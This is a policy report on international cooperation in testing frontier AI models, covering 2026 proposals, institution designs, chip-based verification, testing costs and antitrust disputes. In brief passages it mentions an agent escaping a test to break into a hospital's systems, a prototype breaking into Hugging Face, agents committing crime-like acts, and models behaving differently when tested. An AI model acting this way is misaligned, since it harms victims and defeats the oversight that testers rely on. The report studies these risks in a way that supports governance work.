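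Norway and Britain plan to set out the details of their AI cooperation in a memorandum of understanding, according to Xinhua's *Norway, Britain agree to deepen AI cooperation* (2026). Britain's earlier agreement with Canada is a useful model. In the UK government's *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership*, the two countries agreed to arrange staff exchanges and share computing resources. Norway would probably learn more from placing two engineers at AISI for six months than from regular meetings between officials.

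Cooperation between the United States and China is much more limited. After a summit in September 2026, the US announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. When Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed. He gave no details, according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also said the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks contained this agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

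An incident channel gives each government a way to warn the other, which could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an agent escaped from a Chinese company's test and broke into an American hospital's computers, officials in Washington would need to know quickly whether the break-in was an accident or an attack. The channel doesn't by itself oblige either government to test its developers' models, share results or admit foreign experts.

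The channel can work only as fast as companies report to their own governments. OpenAI did not tell Australia until September about an intrusion in June. On 9 October Trump's AI task force said developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times, which should give American officials information to share through the channel.

### When one country can rely on another's test

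A government that receives another country's test results should first check whether they cover the same model, since a newer checkpoint can do much better, as happened with Mythos Preview. The testing government should share the model file's digital fingerprint and say which safeguards were on. The receiving government can then ask the developer to confirm that it is selling that version.

Countries also need to use the same elicitation settings, and the right settings change over time. In the third joint exercise, raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no extra successes. But newer models gain from larger budgets, so a country that still used the 2025 settings would underestimate a 2026 model. Any agreement on common settings therefore needs regular review.

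Small differences between two countries' scores may be due to chance. The Canadian institute gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. Its true success rate on similar questions could be anywhere from 74% to 89%, so another country's score of 87 would be consistent with the first.

Partners also need to see enough of the work to check it, which they can do without repeating the whole test. If the original testers scored 10% of their transcripts wrongly, a partner who reads 30 at random has about a 96% chance of finding at least one error (1 − 0.9³⁰). A small institute can do that in a few days, but it needs the transcripts, which are more sensitive than the scores.

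Some results also apply abroad better than others. A test of whether a model can break into common software is relevant almost everywhere, because countries use much of the same software. A test of safeguards in English gives much less evidence of how well they work in Kiswahili, and a fraud test built around American banks may miss the scams that worry Kenyan officials. A government that relies on a partner for hacking tests may still need its own tests for local languages and fraud.

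Governments can accept another country's finding that a model failed a safety test more readily than a finding that it passed. If a partner sends an attack that gets past a model's safeguards, the receiving government can try the attack itself. To accept that a model passed, it has to trust the partner's tasks, settings, effort and honesty. Governments that don't fully trust each other, even the United States and China, could therefore start by exchanging confirmed failures.

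## Designing an intergovernmental framework

Governments that share test results today do so voluntarily and can stop at any time. A framework would turn some of these choices into commitments about which models to test, who can check the tests and what happens when a country breaks a commitment. Several governments proposed parts of such a framework in the autumn of 2026. They have signed two non-binding joint texts, but the United States and China have signed neither.

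### The proposals of autumn 2026

Norway and Finland led the first text, the *Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, which the President of the Republic of Finland published on 21 September. Its signatories want companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who get enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure that countries in every region can get evaluations they trust. They also ask UN member states to "explore" creating an international institution that would set standards, enable verification, and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold that calls for a joint response.

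The first list of signatories had leaders from 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa, plus the president of the European Commission, but no company that joined the Bletchley testing agreement has its headquarters in any of those countries. Only five of the International Network's ten members were on the list, and Britain was not among them.

The call demands mandatory tests from companies but doesn't say who would make them mandatory. It also ties the tests to deployment, so they would have missed the OpenAI prototype that broke into Hugging Face.

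Andy Burnham told the UN General Assembly that Britain would act as an "honest broker" and use its G20 presidency to seek one set of global principles and standards for frontier AI, according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. After a meeting in Paris in November, Britain still intended to take these standards to the G20 in 2027, Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) reports. The United States and China both belong to the G20, so a standard agreed there could cover nearly every frontier developer. But the G20 works by consensus, so either country could weaken the text until it required nothing.

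Darren Jones, a former cabinet minister, said Britain should have signed the Norwegian-Finnish call. He thought the government was holding back partly because AISI's special access to American models gives the government a reason to stay aligned with Washington. Burnham answered such criticism by saying the G20 plan would bring together initiatives like Norway's. Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, went much further and called for an international safety agency and a global treaty to pause super-intelligent AI.

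The Paris meeting produced the second joint text, which both governments and companies signed. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments on the first day, 9 November: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. It also adds "verification" to the areas where the signatories want immediate results. Both versions list Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the companies.

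The signatories agreed to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format in a public repository. Developers promised to have ways to shut down the models they control, including during training and internal use. They also promised to support independent evaluation, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The signatories want to align how they classify incidents and to set up rapid alerts, but they promised only to explore whether a new mechanism for cooperation would help.

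*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the declaration contains no shared limits on risk and that CeSIA, a French safety group, complained that it is weak. The complaint is fair, because two governments could publish the same score in the same format and still disagree on whether the model was too dangerous to release. Google, Meta and the United States did not sign, although the US treasury secretary joined the discussion. Still, some of the leading developers signed the Paris declaration, and it covers training and internal use, which the Norwegian-Finnish call leaves out.

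### What the Security Council heard

Two days after the Norwegian-Finnish call, France brought the subject to the UN Security Council. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the meeting as the Council's first specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. According to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026), France argued that AI is a matter of international security because it puts dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise within more people's reach.

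Yoshua Bengio, the AI scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told ambassadors that over the summer AI agents had taken actions "that would be crimes if committed by a human". He called for licensing of frontier AI and rejected the companies' claim that competition leaves them no choice about how fast they move. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that he also wanted a common definition of AI incidents, a shared way to report them, and agreements to promote AI that is safe by design.

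Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for common standards for measuring what models can do and how risky they are. He also proposed secure channels through which governments and operators of critical infrastructure could warn one another of new vulnerabilities. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) quotes him as saying that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone".

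Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested starting with narrow commitments that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. States would also need ways to assess frontier models and verify one another's promises, common tests for misuse and loss of control, and a system for notifying one another of serious incidents. Governments could probably sign the weapons ban fairly quickly, but verifying compliance would be much harder because a secret weapons laboratory would need only one copy of a capable model without safeguards.

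Clément Delangue runs Hugging Face, the victim of the July break-in. He proposed requiring companies to share full records of what their agents did, so that others could learn from an attack. He worried less about powerful AI itself than about only a few companies or countries having it. Hugging Face had used a Chinese model to defend itself because comparable American models had more restrictions, according to Reuters' *AI Leaders Warn UN of Security Risks as Systems Grow More Powerful* (2026).

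All four speakers wanted better reporting of incidents, so it is a natural place to begin. The three executives have interests to protect. Common standards would spare OpenAI and Anthropic from meeting different rules in every country, and Hugging Face's business depends on open models. Their proposals may still be sound, but governments should check who would gain from each one.

The United States rejected the idea. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reports that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said worries about control were no reason to pause AI or "constrain it with new global governance structure". The day before, Donald Trump had told the General Assembly that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control". Kratsios had already rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI" at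 a Council meeting in September 2025, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*.

A serious argument for this refusal is that American companies build most of the leading models, so an international body would mainly regulate Americans, under rules written partly by countries with few developers of their own. The US government also already has early access to many of these models, so it has less to gain than other members. But it has no say over the release of Chinese models such as Kimi K3. Washington has not refused all cooperation. Kratsios objected to dialogue that drifts towards governance, and the United States has agreed to an incident channel with China.

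China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked the Council to make the UN the main channel for governing AI and to reach a broadly agreed framework soon, according to *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. He warned that exclusive blocs would split technical standards and leave systems incompatible. He also invited countries to join the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, which China calls the first intergovernmental body for AI. At another Council debate on 24 November, he urged states not to overstretch the idea of national security or put up technological barriers, according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026).

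This position is convenient for China, which is the target of American controls on chip exports. Fu does not offer foreign testers access to Chinese models in either report. Russia, which also has a veto in the Council, wants each state to set its own controls, according to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026).

### What an institution would have to do

Governments need to decide what they want an institution to do before they choose its design. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart et al., 2023) lists eight possible functions. Four concern research and access: supporting safety research, building agreement on risks and benefits, developing frontier AI, and distributing it. The other four concern rules: setting standards, helping countries apply them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as chips.

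The functions an international framework needs depend on its aim. If governments only want their rules to match, they need to set standards and help one another apply them. Ho and colleagues think that managing dangerous rivalry between states would require an institution to monitor compliance and control inputs, because a standard does little to reassure a country that suspects its rival of cheating. Most of the autumn 2026 proposals concern setting standards. The proposals mention monitoring only as "verification", and nobody has yet explained how it would work.

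The table compares four designs, with the last one split into two versions. The times are rough estimates.

| Design | Who sees the weights | How others check compliance | What a breach costs | How fast it can act | Without the US or China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common standards, national testing | The developer and perhaps its own government | They read transcripts and repeat failed tests | Partners stop accepting the country's results | Months to set up, then days for an alert | Works for models sold in member countries |
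| Certified national regimes, backed by chip supply | The same | An agency audits regulators and tracks chips | No new advanced chips | Years to set up, then months to withdraw a certificate | Fails without the US and is weaker without China |
| International inspectorate | Inspectors, at the developer's site | Inspectors visit and compare what they find with declarations | A public finding, then any sanctions that states agree on | Years to set up, then days if inspectors live nearby | Misses most frontier developers |
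| Shared test site | The site's staff, if they receive a copy | The site runs the tests itself | Loss of access to the site | Perhaps a year to set up, then weeks per test | Works for open-weight models |
| Joint development project | Staff from all the member countries | Members work on the models together | Exclusion from the project | Many years to set up, then at once | The proposed version needs the US but not China |

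### Common standards with national testing

Under the simplest design, member countries would first agree which models to test, at what points in development, and with how much effort. Each country would test the models developed on its territory and send the others a report in a standard format. After a serious incident, it would alert the other members within, say, 72 hours. Every year or two, experts from other members would visit each national testing body and review its work.

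If a country's testing proved careless or dishonest, other members would stop recognizing its results. When 20 members accept one another's results, a developer goes through one full test instead of 20. The country's companies would lose that benefit, which would give them a reason to lobby for better testing at home.

Members would still have to trust a government to test its own national champion honestly. That government might want the company to succeed, or might need its technology for defence. Sending two observers from other countries to each major test would help, provided the developer and its government let them see the transcripts.

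If the United States and China refused to join, this design could still work better than the others. Germany, Canada and the other signatories could require a test report in the standard format for any frontier model sold in their countries, wherever its developer was based. OpenAI and Moonshot would have to comply or give up those customers. However, the signatories could not see what happened during training in California or Beijing, and a company with enough customers elsewhere might stop selling in their countries.

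Most parts of this framework already exist. The International Network has started developing common methods, and the Paris signatories have promised a standard format for their findings. Governments could therefore begin in 2027, sooner than under any design that needs a new treaty.

### Certified regimes, with chips as the incentive

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, offers a stronger incentive: only countries with adequate rules could buy the best AI chips. It works in three steps:

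1. **National rules.** Each country makes its developers give notice of large training runs, assess the risks first, protect the weights and accept independent tests before release.
2. **Certification.** An International AI Agency sets the standard for these national regimes, helps countries meet it and certifies the ones that do.
3. **Chip supply.** Under a Secure Chips Agreement, exporters refuse to sell advanced chips to any country without a certificate.

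To enforce the last step, each chip would get a unique number in a registry, sellers would record every transfer, and auditors would check random samples. Later, built-in features might help show where a chip is or how it is being used.

The agency would examine regulators rather than models, so it would never need the weights. That makes it much easier to accept than foreign inspectors inside a laboratory. Ho and colleagues point to a similar body in finance, the Financial Action Task Force, which assesses countries' anti-money-laundering rules. The task force has no treaty of its own, but it publishes a list of countries that perform poorly, and banks become wary of them.

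Losing access to new chips would set a country back only gradually. Belfield expects the largest training runs to use about 10,000 times as much computation in 2030 as GPT-4 did in 2023, or roughly 3.7 times as much each year (10,000 to the power of one-seventh). At that rate, a country that was level with the leaders when its supply stopped, and could not build its own chips, would have about a fourteenth of their computing power after two years (1 ÷ 3.7²). It could still use its existing chips, so the penalty could not stop a dangerous model that was already in training.

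The larger problem is that the incentive doesn't bind the United States, the main supplier. American companies design the leading chips, and no agency could easily deny the country its own products. Japan and the Netherlands, which both signed the Paris declaration, also control important exports of chip-making equipment, but using those exports to force American compliance would start a severe trade dispute. China would regard the scheme as the kind of technological barrier that Fu condemned and would have another reason to build its own chips.

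Belfield also assumes that progress will keep depending on huge amounts of computation, and accepts that the case would be much weaker if this changed because of better algorithms or training spread over many sites. The full scheme could take years or decades to build, but the registry is worth starting sooner because the other forms of verification need it too.

### An inspectorate and verification between states

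An international inspectorate would go directly to the developers. Countries would declare their large data centres, planned training runs and the resulting models. Inspectors would visit to check the declarations, and would run tests or watch national testers run them. They could work on the developer's computers without taking a copy of the weights. If a country lied or shut inspectors out, the inspectorate would report this to all its members, who would decide on sanctions.

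A country would have to convince its rivals that it had declared every large training run, that the tested model was the one in use, and that its developers still respected any agreed limits after the inspectors left. Digital fingerprints can help show that the model in use is the one that was tested. Checking that limits still hold requires either continuous access to logs or inspectors who stay on site. Hidden training runs are the hardest to rule out, though calculations show that inspectors could catch a large one.

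Belfield describes 10²⁶ calculations as a common threshold for giving a training run extra scrutiny. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second. If training achieves 40% of that, a run at the threshold would need about 2.9 million chip-days, or 29,000 chips for 100 days. In a country with a million registered chips, a hidden run of this size would occupy 2.9% of them. Inspectors who found out what 100 random chips were doing would have about a 95% chance of catching at least one that was part of the run (1 − 0.971¹⁰⁰).

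Belfield describes a proposal for checking chips without visiting each one. An auditor sends puzzles to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that doesn't return an answer in time may be running undeclared work. The auditor learns nothing about the content of the chip's calculations.

Inspectors' odds get worse as training becomes more efficient. Ho and colleagues cite research suggesting that the cost of training a model to a given level falls about tenfold every two years. If the number of chips fell at the same rate, the same model would need only 290 chips after four years, and inspectors would have to check about 10,000 chips for the same chance of finding one of them. Automatic puzzles might make that many checks practical, but they would not find chips that had never entered the registry.

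An inspectorate would also need the United States and China to admit each other's experts to some of their most secret workplaces. Ho and colleagues thought that adequate monitoring across major geopolitical divides would be very difficult, though they noted that rivals could share an interest in the safety of advanced systems. If members referred a breach to the Security Council, the United States, China or Russia could veto any action. An inspectorate without American and Chinese developers would have little to inspect, so this design should wait until both governments want it.

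### How far the nuclear comparison goes

France's foreign minister told the Council that countries must now regulate AI as they once regulated the atom. Belfield, like Ho and colleagues, draws on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries don't divert nuclear material from power stations to weapons.

The nuclear comparison works best for the physical side of AI. Belfield estimates that the largest training run possible by 2030 would need a data centre using five gigawatts, as much as the biggest nuclear power plants produce. A data centre that size would be hard to hide. The AI chip supply chain is even narrower than the nuclear one. For many steps in making the chips, only one to three companies can do the work, while each type of sensitive nuclear equipment has between six and 59 manufacturers. The nuclear bargain, in which countries accept inspection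 in return for help with peaceful uses, could also appeal to governments that fear being left without AI.

The comparison with nuclear inspection fails once training is over. Unlike plutonium, a model can be copied in minutes and sent abroad by anyone with the weights. Nuclear inspectors also know how much missing material would matter, because the IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. No comparable unit measures how dangerous a model is, and its abilities can change with a few days of further training or better tools. A model might also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

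Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the five recognised nuclear powers choose which inspections to accept, while countries that have promised not to build weapons face strict checks. An AI treaty with the same rules would exempt the United States and China, which have the most dangerous models. At the recent pace of AI progress, it would also come far too late if it took as long as the nuclear system did. The IAEA opened in 1957, 12 years after the first atomic bomb, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970.

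Chips and data centres can be counted, so governments should track them with methods borrowed from nuclear inspection. To judge the models themselves, governments need to test them, which is more like the work of a medicines regulator than that of a nuclear inspector.

### A shared test site or a joint project

Countries could pool their money and experts in a shared test site instead of checking one another's work. Suppose 20 countries each want to test the same 20 models a year, and each test takes one team six weeks. Working separately, each country would need three teams, or 60 in all. A shared site could do the same work with three teams, and countries could add tests in their own languages.

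The site would need a developer's permission to test a closed model before release, so it might test few American ones. It wouldn't need permission to test open-weight models, because anyone can download them. A group of countries without the United States or China could therefore test every major open-weight model within weeks of its publication. The group couldn't stop the release, but it could tell all its members what risks their hospitals and banks would soon face. Testing open-weight models is probably the best value for money for the smaller signatories of the Norwegian-Finnish call, which ask for trusted evaluation in every region.

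Belfield's fourth proposal is a joint project to build frontier AI, led by the United States with its allies and companies. It would begin with a pilot, grow if the pilot succeeded, absorb the remaining private projects and eventually seek agreements with adversaries. Governments would then oversee the most powerful models from inside the project. They could test any checkpoint without asking permission and would have fewer sites to guard. Belfield argues that such a project could be safer and more legitimate than one run by a big technology company or a single state.

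The project would be very expensive, since Belfield puts the investment needed for the biggest training runs by 2030 at hundreds of billions of dollars. It would also concentrate great power in a few hands, which was one of the three main threats that Bengio described to the Council. Finally, the same governments would both build and test the models. If they had spent that much money and staked their prestige on a model, their testers would be under pressure to pass it, just as a company's testers are now.

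Leaving China out would also turn the project into an exclusive bloc of the kind Fu opposed, and China would probably respond by speeding up its own work. A joint project on safety research alone would provoke less rivalry. Ho and colleagues compare this option to CERN, the European physics laboratory, but warn that it might struggle to get access to advanced models and could draw safety researchers away from the companies that build those models.

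### Convening states in time

The institution proposed in the Norwegian-Finnish call would convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. A meeting would not commit any state to act, but it could be useful if held early enough.

AISI estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking by four to seven months, so anyone might be able to download a similar model that soon after a closed one crosses a dangerous threshold. Suppose one institute takes two weeks to find the dangerous ability, a second takes a week to confirm it, and governments meet a week later. Governments would then have three to six months to warn likely targets, fix weak software and press developers to guard their weights better. If arranging the meeting took half a year, most of that time would be gone.

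To meet that schedule, members would have to agree on thresholds beforehand and let two testing institutes trigger a meeting without a vote. The American thresholds for hacking are classified, so members would need their own. For example, governments might meet when a model takes over a well-defended simulated network in half of its attempts. A false alarm would take up a few days of officials' time.

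## What testing costs innovation and competition

When a government makes developers wait for a test, their products may reach customers late. Testing also uses experts' time and computing power, and gives outsiders a chance to leak secrets. Small firms and open-weight developers may struggle to meet rules that large companies can easily afford to follow and may have helped write. Fixing one of these problems can make another problem worse. For example, exempting small firms saves them money but may leave a dangerous model untested.

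### Delay, measured against a lead

A six-week delay matters much more to a company that is two months ahead of its rivals than to one that is a year ahead. AISI has measured how far closed models lead open-weight ones at hacking. It finds the earlier closed model whose scores an open model matches and counts the months between their releases. On single hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On simulated networks it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before GLM-5.2. AISI therefore puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

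A six-week test that holds up a release uses up a larger share of the leader's lead as followers get closer. It would use about 35% of a four-month lead or 20% of a seven-month lead, compared with about 14% to 23% at the 2025 lag.

The true lag could be shorter than AISI's estimate, because AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models. For the newest skills, it is probably longer. Kimi K3 has since overtaken GLM-5.2 but still trails the leading American models by a wide margin at offensive hacking, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Open models trail in other areas too. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* cites outside data that put the general gap between open and closed models at four to eight months.

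These figures don't measure how far a company is ahead of its closest competitor, and that lead may be very small. Anthropic and OpenAI released new models on the same day in September. If only one of them had been six weeks late, it could have lost customers to the other, but a six-week delay for both would have given neither much advantage.

The loss also doesn't have to grow with each release. If every model comes out six weeks late but work on the next one starts on time, the lead is six weeks shorter and stays that way. It keeps shrinking only if testing also delays work on the next model, for example because the same engineers have to support the testers.

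Customers also lose when a model is delayed or restricted. In June 2026 the Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5, and the British government then began to assess the harm that losing such models would do. According to Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, one concern was that even a brief delay could hurt productivity and leave British companies more exposed to AI-enabled attacks. A government that delays a model good at finding security flaws should therefore let defenders use it early, under supervision.

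Launches that a government test has delayed are much harder to find. At a hearing in July, published as the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026), the MP Charlie Maynard said that AISI had only interim results for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of a compressed testing window. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, disputed that AISI had been unable to evaluate the models. But if Maynard was right about the window, the test was cut short to fit the developer's schedule and did not delay the launch.

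The best way to reduce delay is to run most of the testing alongside development. If four of the six weeks overlap with the developer's own final checks, the release slips by two weeks, or about 7% to 12% of the lead. But the testers spend those four weeks on a version that the developer is still changing, so they need to repeat the most important tests on the final one. A fixed deadline also limits the delay, but it lets an untested model through if the testing body is short of staff.

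### Staff, computing time and secrets

The computing needed for testing costs little. Ten full attempts at one of AISI's simulated networks cost about $850 with Claude Opus 4.6, at the developer's advertised price, and about $12 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Staff cost more. If six specialists, each costing $300,000 a year, spent six weeks on a model, their time would cost about $208,000, well under 1% of the hundreds of millions of dollars it takes to develop a leading system.

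For a large developer, the delay costs far more than the test. According to a Bloomberg report that Kahn cites, Anthropic's revenue in August was running at $65 billion a year, or $1.25 billion a week. If a six-week delay cost the company 1% of its sales in that period, it would lose $75 million. A government that wants to keep costs down should therefore be willing to spend more on testers if they finish sooner.

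People who can test frontier models are hard to find because the developers want to hire them too. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, suggests that private organisations authorised and inspected by the government could do the testing instead of a public agency. This could add capacity quickly, since private groups can pay more than a ministry. But they would recruit from the same small pool, and they might be lenient with developers that could switch to another tester.

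The harm from leaks is the hardest to estimate because there is little public evidence about them. The closest case is still the 2023 leak of Meta's LLaMA. If a theft of the weights wiped out a five-month lead (about 22 weeks), thefts would have to follow more than a quarter of all tests to set developers back as much, on average, as a six-week delay for every test.

That is very unlikely, so leaks are a weak commercial argument against testing. They matter much more for public safety. Keeping the weights on the developer's servers deals with most of the danger but also rules out some of the most revealing tests.

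### Small firms and open-weight developers

Much of the cost of following a rule is the same for every company, so it takes up a larger share of a small company's revenue. In a hypothetical case where a full test and its paperwork cost $2 million a year, a developer with $500 million in sales would spend 0.4% of its revenue on them, while one with $10 million would spend 20%. This is why most proposals have a size threshold.

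Anthropic has supported such thresholds. In a post on X in August, which The Code reproduces, Amodei wrote that California's SB 53 exempts companies below $500 million. He added that the testing process Anthropic has advocated to the White House would test frontier models more rigorously than less advanced ones, which would favour challengers.

A revenue threshold is weak because a model's danger doesn't depend on its developer's sales. An open-weight developer may give its best model away and earn very little, so the rule could exempt a model that nobody can withdraw after release. A threshold based on training compute is better, but it becomes outdated as developers learn to train more capable models with less compute. Governments could instead pay for a quick automated test of any model that might be near the frontier, and give the full test only to those with worrying scores. A small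 firm with a harmless model would then lose a few days and pay almost nothing.

Open-weight developers have more to lose from strict testing than other firms of their size, because they need stronger evidence of safety to pass. The public would also lose some of the benefits of open models. AISI notes that organisations can run these models without sending data to the developer, adapt them, and rely on them not to change without warning. Some safety research, including AISI's own, also depends on access to the weights. Governments should reserve the demanding tests for the few open models that would add a new danger, and leave the rest alone.

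### Rules shaped by the largest companies

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator serves the companies it is supposed to control. In February 2024, a House of Lords committee warned of a "real and growing" risk of regulatory capture in AI, according to SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024). The committee also called for mandatory safety tests for high-risk models, so it evidently thought a government could require testing without its regulator being captured.

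David Sacks, formerly Donald Trump's AI adviser, accuses Anthropic of deliberately seeking regulatory capture. Kahn reports Sacks's claim that the company uses fear of AI to win strict rules that only it can easily follow. Amodei replies that Anthropic tries to write proposals that slow down frontier companies and help smaller ones, and that the effect of regulation depends on its content.

The exemptions support Amodei's position on start-ups, but they do less for a mid-sized challenger. A company with revenue of $500 million would be about 1/130th the size of Anthropic and would already have lost its exemption under SB 53. Lighter tests for weaker models would help it for longer, but it would face the full test just as its model became good enough to compete with the leaders. That seems unavoidable if the test is meant to catch dangerous abilities, but it is a good reason to make the full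 test fast and cheap and to give newcomers the same priority for testing as established companies.

Capture can also make rules too weak. The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October drew criticism for being softer than one already before Congress. Legislators can guard against either danger without working out a company's motives. They can ask who would be unable to meet a proposed rule and which known incidents it would have missed, and they can publish the drafts they receive. They will still depend on the companies for much of their technical knowledge until governments have enough experts of their own.

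### The race as a two-company game

A simple game shows why a company might skip a test that it would prefer everyone to take. Two companies, A and B, each decide whether to wait for a test or ship early. The numbers represent how good each result is for each company overall.

| | B waits | B ships early |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A ships early** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

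If B waits, A gets 4 by shipping early and 3 by waiting. If B ships early, A gets 2 by doing the same and 1 by waiting. Shipping early is therefore A's best choice whatever B does, and the same is true for B. In this prisoner's dilemma, both ship early and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had waited.

Now suppose the government imposes a penalty of 2 on shipping early. If B waits, A gets 3 by waiting and 2 by shipping early (4 − 2). If B ships early, A gets 1 by waiting and 0 by shipping early (2 − 2). Waiting is now best for both companies, so neither pays the penalty and each gets 3 instead of the 2 it would get without the rule.

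If the penalty binds only A, A waits and B ships early. A gets 1 and B gets 4. A is worse off than with no rule, when it got 2, and B gains from A's compliance.

This is the best argument for international rules, but it also shows when a national rule is enough. OpenAI and Anthropic are both American, so Congress could bind them both without any other country's agreement. A national rule puts a country's companies at a disadvantage only against rivals it doesn't cover. A government can cover more of those rivals by applying the rule to every model sold in its market, wherever the developer is based. In this game, a company gains 1 by shipping early, so the penalty must be greater than 1 to deter it. A foreign company with few sales in the country may lose less than that, in which case it will still ship early.

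Enforcement matters in the same way. If the government catches only some of the companies that break the rule, the expected penalty is the full penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught. With a penalty of 2, that chance has to be above 50% for the rule to work.

The conclusions depend heavily on the payoffs. Both companies get 3 rather than 2 only if the test benefits them, for instance by preventing an accident that would turn the public against the whole industry. If the test were useless, both would be better off without it, and the penalty would only make them waste time. The payoffs also leave out the public, which may value preventing a disaster far more than either company does.

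The game also assumes a large reward for being first. If shipping early against a patient rival were worth 2.5 instead of 4, each company would wait if it expected the other to wait. The companies would then need reassurance more than a penalty, and a government could reassure them by announcing that both had submitted their models for testing.

Real companies release models repeatedly. Suppose each company waits until the other ships early once, then ships early itself in every later round. Shipping early first gains a company 1 now and loses it 1 in every later round. If it values each round at a fraction *d* of the one before, the later losses add up to *d* ÷ (1 − *d*), which is at least 1 when *d* is 0.5 or more. Two patient companies could therefore keep waiting without any law. But each has to be able to see what the other is doing, and this is harder with five companies than with two.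 A company that expects the next model to decide the whole race also has little reason to care about later rounds.

### The antitrust dispute over slowing down

Companies that see themselves in such a race might agree to slow down together, but in the United States that could break the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to improve products more slowly looks like one.

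On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing down. He wrote that the government could help by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favourably the same day. Altman later said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption, and his policy chief confirmed that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

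Six days after the essay, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued all four companies in Buist v. Anthropic. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country and argue that slower progress makes a subscription worth less. They seek triple damages and a court order (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). Their case rests almost entirely on public statements. They describe an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", and say Amodei's request for a waiver suggests the companies knew the legal risk. They don't claim that the safety concerns are fake or object to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption.

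The plaintiffs still have to show that the companies made an agreement, since several executives can praise the same idea without one. The confirmed weeks of joint work may help their case more than the essay does, but working together on safety isn't the same as agreeing to delay products. It will also be hard to show that subscribers lost anything, since Anthropic and OpenAI both released new models four days after the suit.

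Even a weak lawsuit can make companies' lawyers cautious about safety talks, so the question of an antitrust exemption remains. Senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*), but Congress had not enacted any exemption by the time of the suit. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both regulation and an antitrust shield. By October the administration was calling the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, which describes the exemption the companies wanted as broad. The waiver in Amodei's essay, by contrast, is narrow. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to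 Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse, though they accept that safety talks should go ahead in some form.

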